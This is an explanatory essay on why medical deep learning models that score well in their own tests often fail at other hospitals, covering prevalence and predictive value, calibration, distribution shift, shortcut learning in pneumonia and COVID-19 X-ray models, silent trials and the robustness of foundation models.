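# The reliability of deep learning in medicine and other high-stakes fields: how models fail, how failure is studied, and how much evidence is enough

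## What reliability means and how it is measured

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The software is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on cases whose answers people already know and adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match those answers. The trained network is called a model. Hospitals use models to read X-rays and eye scans and to estimate which patients are about to get worse, and doctors and patients now ask medical questions of models that produce text.

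A model is reliable if it performs as well on patients in actual use as its tests led people to expect, and continues to do so. Many models fall short of this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide to testing models that predict disease, describes the common pattern in which performance looks excellent in the developers' own data but is much lower in separate data, sometimes even when both come from the same population.

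The gap matters most in high-stakes fields, where errors do serious harm that is hard to reverse and falls on someone other than the developer. A missed pneumonia can kill the patient, and a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone who never agreed to try the product. The stakes also vary within medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that guides surgeons during gallbladder removal, recommends stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible step. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* likewise ties the stages of testing to the possible consequences and whether they are reversible.

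### A pneumonia detector in three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one type of network on chest X-rays from different American hospitals, then tested each version on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and from other hospitals. The 158,323 images came from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, or known answers, came from radiologists' written reports. Software searched the Mount Sinai and NIH reports for mentions of pneumonia, and people read the Indiana reports.

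For the version trained on Mount Sinai's images, the researchers used 70% of the hospital's patients for training and 10% to decide when to stop training, and held back the remaining 20% for the final test. They split the data by patient, so no one's X-rays appeared in more than one set. Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data is called internal validation. It helps detect a network that has merely memorised its training examples.

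The model gives each X-ray a score. Discrimination is how well those scores rank people who have the condition above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The model reached 0.802 on Mount Sinai's held-out patients.

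A hospital can't act on a ranking alone. It also needs a threshold, the score above which an output counts as an alert. Other measures depend on this threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test doesn't flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what matters to a doctor looking at an alert. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition. Zech and colleagues imagined a screening programme meant to miss very few cases, set the threshold to give 95% sensitivity, and then applied the Mount Sinai model to data from the other two sources.

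| Test images from | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai (home) | 34.2% | 0.802 | 95.0% | 43.2% | 48.2% |
| NIH | 1.2% | 0.717 | 95.1% | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.756 | 97.4% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

About half of the model's pneumonia alerts were correct at the hospital where it was trained. At NIH, one in seventy was correct, and the model flagged more than four in five of the X-rays without pneumonia.

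Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.674 to 0.838 and includes the AUROC at the home hospital. It is unclear from these data whether ranking got worse at Indiana. The researchers also reset the threshold at each site to reach the target sensitivity. A hospital that received the model with its threshold already fixed would have seen different results, quite possibly lower sensitivity. The thirtyfold difference in prevalence is partly a difference in labelling, because the Mount Sinai software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's images also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

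Other chest X-ray models have done better on outside data. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, 2021) tested eight of them, without any adjustment, on an external dataset. None did significantly worse than radiologists, and five did significantly better. All eight performed worse on smartphone photographs of X-rays, but only three did significantly worse than the radiologists. Zech and colleagues instead compared each model with its own performance on data from where it was trained, so a model could do worse by their measure and still match a radiologist.

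### What a positive result is worth

The fall in PPV from 48% to 1.4% looks like a broken model. Mostly it is arithmetic.

Take 1,000 people and a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. If prevalence is 10%, then 100 people are sick and 900 are healthy. The model flags 90 of the sick. It also flags a tenth of the healthy, which is another 90. So 90 of 180 alerts are right, and PPV is 50%. Now move the same model to a population with a prevalence of 1%. Ten people are sick and 990 are healthy, the model flags 9 of the sick and 99 of the healthy, and 9 alerts in 108 are right. PPV is about 8%. In general:

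PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In this example, the model lost much of its usefulness even though its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, and its AUROC could have stayed the same too. Restoring a PPV of 50% at 1% prevalence would require raising specificity from 90% to about 99.1%, which is much harder than it looks.

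How much usefulness is lost depends on what an alert triggers. An alert still raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to 8%, which may well justify an inexpensive second check but would hardly justify an operation. Staff may also stop following up on alerts if they must investigate eleven false ones for every real case.

By the formula, if the pneumonia model had kept its home sensitivity and specificity at NIH, its PPV there would have been about 2.0%. Its actual PPV was 1.4%, about a third lower, because it also discriminated less well on NIH's images. Nearly all of the drop in PPV therefore came from the rarity of pneumonia in those images.

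One product often looks for several conditions, and its alerts can be much less reliable for the rarer ones, even in the same setting. Of the 940 patients in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, 21.0% had a visible pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 2.2% had a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). If a detector had 90% sensitivity and specificity for both conditions, about 71% of its effusion alerts and 17% of its pneumothorax alerts would be correct in these patients.

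Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about which error is worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose the more extensive operation at a threshold of 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women will have more surgery than they needed for each woman whose cancer gets the right operation. Clinicians in several countries told the ADNEX researchers they would consider thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold accepts up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer, and a 40% threshold accepts up to one and a half. Statistics computed from the data cannot determine which threshold is right. Van Calster and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, there is no AUROC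 above which a model counts as useful.

### What an average conceals

A model can do well on one metric and still fail in a way that the metric doesn't measure. Poor calibration is the clearest example. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases it puts at 20% turn out positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would stay at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be given a risk below 1% and advised against the larger operation.

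An average over all patients can also hide poor performance in a subgroup, which is a part of the patient population, defined by age, sex, race, disease type or equipment, in which researchers measure performance separately. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the example of a sepsis model trained on data in which most sepsis cases came from intensive care. The model may learn to treat being in intensive care as a sign of sepsis, and then underestimate the risk for a patient on a general ward who has all the symptoms. Its overall score will still look good if most sepsis cases in the test set also come from intensive care.

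Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Statisticians classify it by what has changed. Drift is distribution shift that arises over time at the same site, such as after a hospital replaces its scanners. A yearly average of the model's performance can hide the resulting decline because it combines the good months before the change with the bad months after it.

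Pooling data from several hospitals can make a model look successful when it isn't, which is worse than blurring a failure. Zech and colleagues also trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, and on held-out images from both it scored an AUROC of 0.931, the best internal result in the study. The same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure can be higher than both because AUROC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. Given the prevalence at each hospital, roughly 73% of these pairs in the pooled test match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with an X-ray without pneumonia from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which is very easy for a network to do. One that the team trained for the purpose named the right hospital for more than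 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The researchers then tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked everything from Mount Sinai above everything from NIH, and it scored 0.861. The hospital had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

Accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, can be nearly the same for two conditions even when the model misses far more cases of one than the other. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial named LuAna, lists results for a model that looks for several findings. The model's accuracy was 81% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 80% for pneumothorax, but its sensitivity, the share of actual cases it detects, was 55% for atelectasis and 100% for pneumothorax.

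### The usual sequence of studies

No single test exposes all of this, so researchers have settled on a rough order of studies. The six steps below follow *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs. Similar lists appear across the medical literature.

| Step | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
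| Internal validation | Developers test the model on held-out data from the training source | Did it learn anything that holds for new patients from the same place? |
| External validation | Researchers test it on data from a source that contributed nothing to training | Does that still hold for other hospitals' patients? |
| Silent running | The model scores live patients and staff do not see the output | Does it work here, on data as they arrive today? |
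| Small live study | A few clinicians see the output and use it | Do people understand it, and what goes wrong when they act on it? |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, doctors or hospitals get the model | Does using it change care or health for the better? |
| Monitoring in use | The hospital tracks performance and outcomes after adoption | Is it still working? |

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, set a comparable ladder beside the phases of drug testing. The parallel holds up to a point. A drug acts on the body, whereas a model changes nothing until a person reads its output and does something different, so its effect depends on who reads it and in what circumstances. (All six of these researchers worked for IBM, which sold medical AI. They recommend that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools.)

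Definitions of external validation vary slightly. Van Calster and colleagues also include testing on data from a later period at the same hospital, which is an easier test than data from a different hospital. It helps to check which kind a study used.

Silent running is the least familiar step and perhaps the most useful for the effort it takes. Staff care for patients as usual while the model runs in the background, and researchers later compare its output with what happened. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model this way at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model predicts from ultrasound whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.50 in silent running on 523 kidneys. It flagged every kidney in the silent run, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

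The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than the training group and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adding age and side as inputs brought the AUROC to 0.51. The team then found that the training images were JPEGs, while many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. Specificity at the chosen threshold recovered only to 32%, against 69% in the original test, so the model ranked patients well again but still gave many false positives. After retraining on the silent data as well, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. This kind of bug harms nobody in a silent trial, but in live use the model would have marked every child for possible surgery, and staff would probably have switched it off within a week.

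Kwong and colleagues then checked subgroups and reported 100% sensitivity in girls. However, only six obstructed kidneys in that last dataset belonged to girls. By the standard exact calculation, detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

Silent trials vary a great deal in practice. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUROC and similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the patient. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce an international group that aims to write some. They propose that hospitals use the silent period not only to measure accuracy but also to choose thresholds, see whether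 the tool fits into daily work, and check fairness among local patients.

Small live studies are small for good reason, but their results support only limited conclusions. Before the LuAna trial, the developers tested their model on 30 cases in real time and found no statistically significant differences. Thirty cases are enough to reveal a confusing screen or a dropped connection, but too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75%. The planned trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which sites switch to the new tool one after another until all have it, so researchers can compare sites that have switched with sites still waiting.

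Many products never complete the sequence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* sorts eye-imaging products by the strongest kind of study behind each. LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease, has a randomised trial, while OphtAI has only retrospective studies, which run a model on old records. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for oversight after adoption but limited direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models.

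### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the argument about medical AI comes from using one word, "works", for three different claims.

The claim that **a model is accurate** means that it scored well on some set of cases. Internal validation can support this claim, and most published evidence is internal validation or something not much stronger. AHRQ cites a systematic review of more than 500 deep learning studies in radiology with a median diagnostic accuracy of 89.4%, but many of those studies had no external validation or had a high risk of bias. The median describes performance on the studies' datasets, and a hospital would be unwise to treat it as a forecast of accuracy on its own patients.

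**The model is accurate here.** This claim is about a particular hospital, with its own scanners, patients, file formats and prevalence, over a particular period. External validation makes the claim more plausible, but only local data can establish it. The Toronto model was accurate, but not under local conditions, even though the same institution had built it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make this point in their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A validation study measures a model's performance at one place and time, so "validated" does not describe a permanent property of the software.

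The claim that **patients do better when a model is used** is about cause and effect, so accuracy figures cannot establish it, even if they are high and measured locally. Testing it requires comparing care with the model to care without it. Park and colleagues make the same point about studies that compare doctors with machines. If a tool is meant to assist doctors, the informative comparison is between doctors who have it and doctors who do not. Rajpurkar's five models that beat radiologists therefore do not settle whether using them helps patients.

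Even a trial may not establish the third claim. A process outcome is a result about care, such as the detection rate or the time a radiologist spends per image, while a patient outcome is something that happens to the patient, such as death, illness or readmission. Improving process outcomes often does not improve patient outcomes. According to the gallbladder review, better technical performance or workflow cannot substitute for a reduction in bile duct injuries, though major injuries are so rare that showing a reduction will probably take many hospitals and years of follow-up.

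A model's performance and its effect on patients can also diverge after adoption. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish monitoring a model's performance from monitoring patient outcomes, and both from studies that can show causation. A model may keep its discrimination and calibration for years while clinicians gradually change how they work, until its alerts no longer lead to any action. Performance can also drift without harming patients, because clinicians notice which predictions have gone bad and override them.

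## Why a model that passes its own test can fail elsewhere

Internal validation tests a model only on patients from the same source as its training data. A model that passes may still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital after something has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

In this section, x is the model's input, such as an X-ray, and y is the patient's true condition, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The letter p denotes probabilities at the hospital that supplied the training data, and q denotes probabilities at the hospital that wants to use the model. At the training hospital, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, p(x) describes how common each kind of image is, p(y | x) is the chance of disease given a particular image, and p(x | y) describes how common each kind of image is among patients with or without the disease.

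Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, q(x) ≠ p(x), that leaves the probability of disease given the input unchanged, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older people. Its X-rays will now show more scarring and more enlarged hearts, but the chance of pneumonia given a particular image stays the same.

In label shift, the prevalence of a disease changes but its appearance does not. If p is the training distribution and q is the distribution where the model is used, then q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model built in August from data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak would explain the increase, because it makes more people ill without changing how pneumonia looks in an image. If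 the odds of pneumonia in the population rise fivefold, so do the odds that a patient with a given image has it, and a model still calibrated to August's odds will tend to underestimate the risk.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) that a change in prevalence alone doesn't explain. For example, one hospital might label an X-ray as pneumonia because the radiologist mentioned the possibility, while another hospital would not give the same X-ray that label.

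All three occur together when a model moves between real hospitals. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, Mount Sinai and NIH differed in prevalence, labelling and the average age of their patients, which was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Labeling X-rays costs money because someone has to establish what each patient really had. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can determine a model's accuracy at a new hospital from unlabeled X-rays without assumptions about how that hospital differs from the one where the model was developed.

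Two imaginary hospitals have identical X-rays, some of which show a faint haze at the base of the lung. In one hospital the haze is early pneumonia, and in the other it is harmless scarring from dust in a local industry. A model that calls the haze pneumonia is right in the first hospital and wrong in the second. But any method that estimates the model's accuracy from the training hospital's labelled data and the new, unlabelled images will give the same estimate for both hospitals, because its inputs are the same. The estimate must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

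The general proof works the same way. Suppose two versions of q(y | x) fit everything the hospital knows but disagree about some images. A model can then be built that answers "healthy" wherever the first version gives the higher chance of disease, and "sick" wherever the second does. This model makes more errors if the first version is true than if the second is. So the hospital can know the accuracy of every possible model only if its assumptions allow just one q(y | x). Anyone who knew q(y | x) could write down the best possible model, which is why Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

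The hospital can still make the estimate by reweighting its labelled home cases by q(x)/p(x), provided two assumptions hold. If a kind of image is three times as common at the new hospital, each home case of that kind counts three times. The first assumption is covariate shift. The second is that every kind of image at the new hospital also occurred at the home hospital, which may not be true if the new hospital uses a different scanner.

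If the hospital assumes label shift, the model's sensitivity and specificity carry over, and the share of patients it flags reveals the new prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lipton and colleagues prove that the many-disease version of this calculation converges on the right answer even when the model is biased or inaccurate, provided its training data contained every condition and its outputs distinguish the conditions at all. (Epidemiologists had a version in the 1960s.)

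It is hard to know which assumption to make. For example, suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a hospital where prevalence is 10%, so it flags 180 of every 1,000 patients. At a new hospital, it flags 260 of every 1,000. Three explanations follow. To keep the arithmetic simple, the covariate row treats the alert as the only input.

| Explanation for the extra alerts | Patients with pneumonia | Correct alerts | Accuracy |
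|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: more people have pneumonia | 200 | 180 of 260 (69%) | 90% |
| Covariate shift: more people have suspicious-looking X-rays, each with the same risk as at home | 139 | 130 of 260 (50%) | 86% |
| Concept shift: a new scanner makes some healthy lungs look cloudy | 100 | 90 of 260 (35%) | 82% |

The alert count is the same in every row, so the hospital can't use it to tell which row is correct. Garg and colleagues give an example in which even someone who knew the full distribution of the new images could not tell covariate shift from label shift, although the two always imply different error rates. Without labels, the hospital can detect only that something has changed. To learn more it needs diagnoses, though not many. If doctors confirmed the diagnosis for 100 of the 260 alerts, they would expect about 69, 50 or 35 of the alerts to be correct, depending on the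 row, and chance would seldom make one of these results look like another.

There are still practical ways to estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues use labelled data from the original setting to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy there. The share of new cases above the same threshold is their estimate of accuracy in the new place. Across a range of public image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It must still fail on some shifts, as Garg and colleagues note, and a hospital cannot tell from unlabelled data whether it is facing one of them.

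### Networks that recognise the hospital

A difference between hospitals does the most damage when the model relies on it. The inflated score of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model on pooled images suggested that it relied on such a difference, but Mount Sinai and NIH differ in too many ways for that score to prove what the model was using.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which they controlled the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals. They assembled five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

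| Prevalence in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the model scored at home, but its score at Indiana did not improve. With balanced data, the two scores matched. In the table, the unbalanced models also seem to do worse at Indiana than the balanced one, but this is less certain because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the confidence intervals for the best and worst scores there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 against 0.552 to 0.730).

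It would be hard to remove the clues that reveal which hospital an X-ray came from. Radiographers place a small metal token in the corner of the field to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Covering the token wouldn't be enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The problem can also arise within a single hospital. A network sorted all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai's portable X-rays correctly by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's scanners stored images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so recognising the department could help a network predict it.

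Testing a model at other hospitals doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled pneumothorax show a tube. A model that detects the tube instead of the pneumothorax could pass a test at any hospital and still miss the condition in a new patient who hasn't been treated yet.

### COVID-19 models and their two sources

In 2020 many groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt similar models and examined how they made their predictions.

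The training data had an obvious flaw, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. The 408 positive images came from an online collection that volunteers and researchers had gathered largely from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, all taken at one American hospital before the pandemic. Any feature that distinguished the sources, even an arrow drawn by a journal author, therefore predicted COVID-19 perfectly in the training data. When the team tested the models on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, their predictive performance fell by half.

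Simpler networks showed the same gap, so excess complexity did not explain it. Another possible explanation was concept shift, a change in the task itself. Journals print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a person can test positive with clear lungs. But the gap remained when the team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

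The team then examined what the models were using. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The team also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives. In a GAN, one network alters images while another learns to tell the results from real ones. The GANs clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

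Neither technique proves that a model depends on a feature, so the team edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the model's predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders up to the top edge of the picture raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two sources had stood differently.

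Two further results suggest that the problem goes beyond careless data collection. First, the researchers trained models on the Spanish data, where both classes came from the same region and the same research group published them. Those models also did well on test data from the same source and badly on outside data. Second, some shortcuts were available in both datasets. Networks could detect patient positioning, the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex from images in either one. Because an external test can't expose shortcuts that still work on the outside data, part of the performance that remained there may have come from shortcuts as well.

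### Contrast and sharpness

A careful team can spot markers and arrows on an X-ray and crop them out. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two shortcuts that cropping can't remove: an image's overall contrast and its sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing. Disease also appears as differences in contrast and fine detail, so these properties are hard to separate from the signs of disease.

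The researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and altered the contrast (or, in a separate run, the sharpness) of one half. Because all the X-rays were normal, a network trained to tell the halves apart could only learn the alteration. The researchers tested these "detective" networks in two ways before using them on a suspect dataset. They first used COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectives should have been unable to separate the two classes, and they scored between 0.47 and 0.56. The researchers then planted a difference between the classes in the same data, and the detectives separated them perfectly, as expected.

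They then tested the detectives on four public or private COVID-19 collections. On the three that medical professionals had curated, the AUROC was near 0.5, which is chance level. On COVIDx, an early and popular public dataset, a detective with no information about disease separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast.

| Training data | AUROC at home | Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-centre collection |
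|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A buyer comparing the models' scores on their home test data would have picked the worse model by a wide margin. COVIDx and the Henry Ford data surely differ in other respects, so the table doesn't show that contrast and sharpness caused the whole collapse. It does show that a modest home score can be the more accurate guide to how a model performs elsewhere. It also helps explain the Spanish result, where taking both classes from the same region was not enough to make them comparable. DeGrave and colleagues had paired COVID-19 X-rays from across the Valencia region with older negatives from a single hospital there, whereas the Valencian dataset that passed Zhang's check drew both classes from the same 11 hospitals in the same three months.

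### Ten models from one recipe

Shortcuts of this kind come from a defect in the data, so every model trained on the same data should share them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a different failure. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the held-out test can't show whether that model will work well elsewhere.

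The researchers looked for this by training the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values. They then compared the resulting models on stress tests, evaluations built to probe a particular weakness.

Researchers made ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) would not readily explain all of the difference. Two copies with almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied in their accuracy on different skin types. That evidence is weak, because only one of the four skin types tested showed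 variation beyond what sampling noise could easily produce (p = 0.03).

Using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They used three network designs with five random seeds each, and all 15 versions scored within about two points of one another on a 100-point scale. Hospitals tend to run routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests on patients who worry the staff, so the time and type of a test can indicate risk for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed their predictions for many patients, and the two sets of patients were mostly different.

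A stress-test result therefore applies only to one trained copy of a model. If the manufacturer retrains the model on the same data with the same code, the old result may not hold. D'Amour and colleagues report the eye and skin results relative to the normal variation between copies, which is good evidence that the copies differ but doesn't tell us much about whether the differences would affect patients.

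### Training methods and more varied data

Several types of training method aim to make models robust to shift. Reweighting makes the training set resemble the target population. Domain adaptation trains a network so that an image's source can no longer be determined from the network's internal representation. Invariance methods compare data from several hospitals and keep the relations that hold in all of them. Disentanglement aims to represent the disease and the confounding factor in separate parts of the network. Each method assumes that something stays the same, so by the impossibility argument none can work for every shift.

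Sometimes the assumption is false. DeGrave and colleagues point out that domain adaptation can't help with the COVID-19 data because every positive image comes from one source, so removing information about the source would also remove information about the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which benchmarks methods for separating disease features from confounding ones, describes the aim as learning the causal mechanism behind the disease label instead of a correlation produced by a confounder. Such methods generally need someone to identify the confounder first. At Mount Sinai, the researchers discovered the inverted colours only by looking through the images.

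When people know what a model should ignore, they can sometimes fix it without lowering its score on the home test. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney data and retrained the model, and it scored just as well on the home test. This is consistent with underspecification, because if many models do equally well on that test, some of them may do so without using the time stamps. Averaging all the copies of the model is less promising, because some of them are bad.

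The most common remedy is to train on data from more hospitals, and the pneumonia study gives it qualified support. At Indiana, the model trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model. The intervals overlap heavily, so this may be luck, but pooling certainly didn't make the model fail at Indiana. It did make the internal test misleading, since that test gave an AUROC of 0.931. The Henry Ford model also performed well elsewhere, although its data came from a single health system. This evidence suggests that collecting data from sick and healthy patients in the same way matters at least as much as collecting it in many places.

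### Large pre-trained models

The experiments described so far date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly used older networks. Developers today often start with a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images, sometimes with accompanying text, and adapt it to a particular task. They hope that a network trained on such varied data will be harder to fool.

An early comparison by D'Amour and colleagues hinted that scale can raise average accuracy without making copies of a model perform alike. They tested 50 copies of a standard image classifier and 30 copies of a larger one pre-trained on some 300 million photographs. On heavily pixelated pictures, the larger model was right 56% of the time and the standard one 20%. But the accuracy of the larger model's copies still varied about nineteen times as much on low-contrast pictures as on clean ones.

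Studies from 2025 and 2026 find something similar in medicine, most clearly in pathology models, which read microscope slides of tissue. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes work in which many of these models encoded the medical centre that prepared a slide more strongly than the biology on it. These newer networks have the same hospital-recognition problem seen in 2018. The review also describes a small model, trained to imitate a larger one, that was less affected by changes in stain and scanner than bigger models were.

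*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested pathology models on degraded images. Several mid-sized models performed best. The smallest models and older general-purpose networks did worse, while models with a billion parameters or more did no better than the mid-sized ones and sometimes did worse. The study also used a check that any developer could copy, comparing a model's score on an ordinary random split of a dataset with its score on a split designed to make the test data differ from the training data.

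For breast X-rays, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) compared 15 pre-trained networks on outside data. The researchers froze each network and trained only a simple final layer, to compare what the networks had learned in pre-training. Two models pre-trained on mammograms paired with text did best overall, though DINOv3, a general vision model, was competitive with them. Further pre-training on a single mammography dataset did not improve performance on outside data, which suggests that more images from one place do not make up for a lack of variety.

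How developers adapt a model also affects its reliability. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of image damage, 28 of them specific to medical imaging, across eight types of scan. Some of the models that outline organs or lesions had been adapted with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. These lost nearly twice as much performance as models whose developers had retrained every weight. In answering questions about images, specialised medical models lost less than 20%, while Gemini-2.5-flash, a general model that Google has since superseded, lost 54%. The general models started with higher accuracy, so the larger drop doesn't by itself make them the worse choice for damaged images.

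Shortcuts are still a problem. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that realistically edits a patient's real chest X-ray, so that researchers can see whether a model's other answers change when they shouldn't. The results indicate that leading models trained to detect many findings at once may be using one finding as a stand-in for another. Training on many findings is standard, and Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both trained their networks on extra diagnoses because it was supposed to improve them. Edited images need checking too. Zhang and colleagues found that X-rays from a different generator, RoentGen, looked convincing but differed from real ones in contrast so consistently that a detector could nearly always tell them apart.

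### From a mechanism to a rate

An experiment is the best way to show that a mechanism exists. The training groups differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals, so the split caused the score on test data from those hospitals to rise from 0.74 to 0.90. Observing models in real hospitals could hardly show this as clearly, because too much else would vary.

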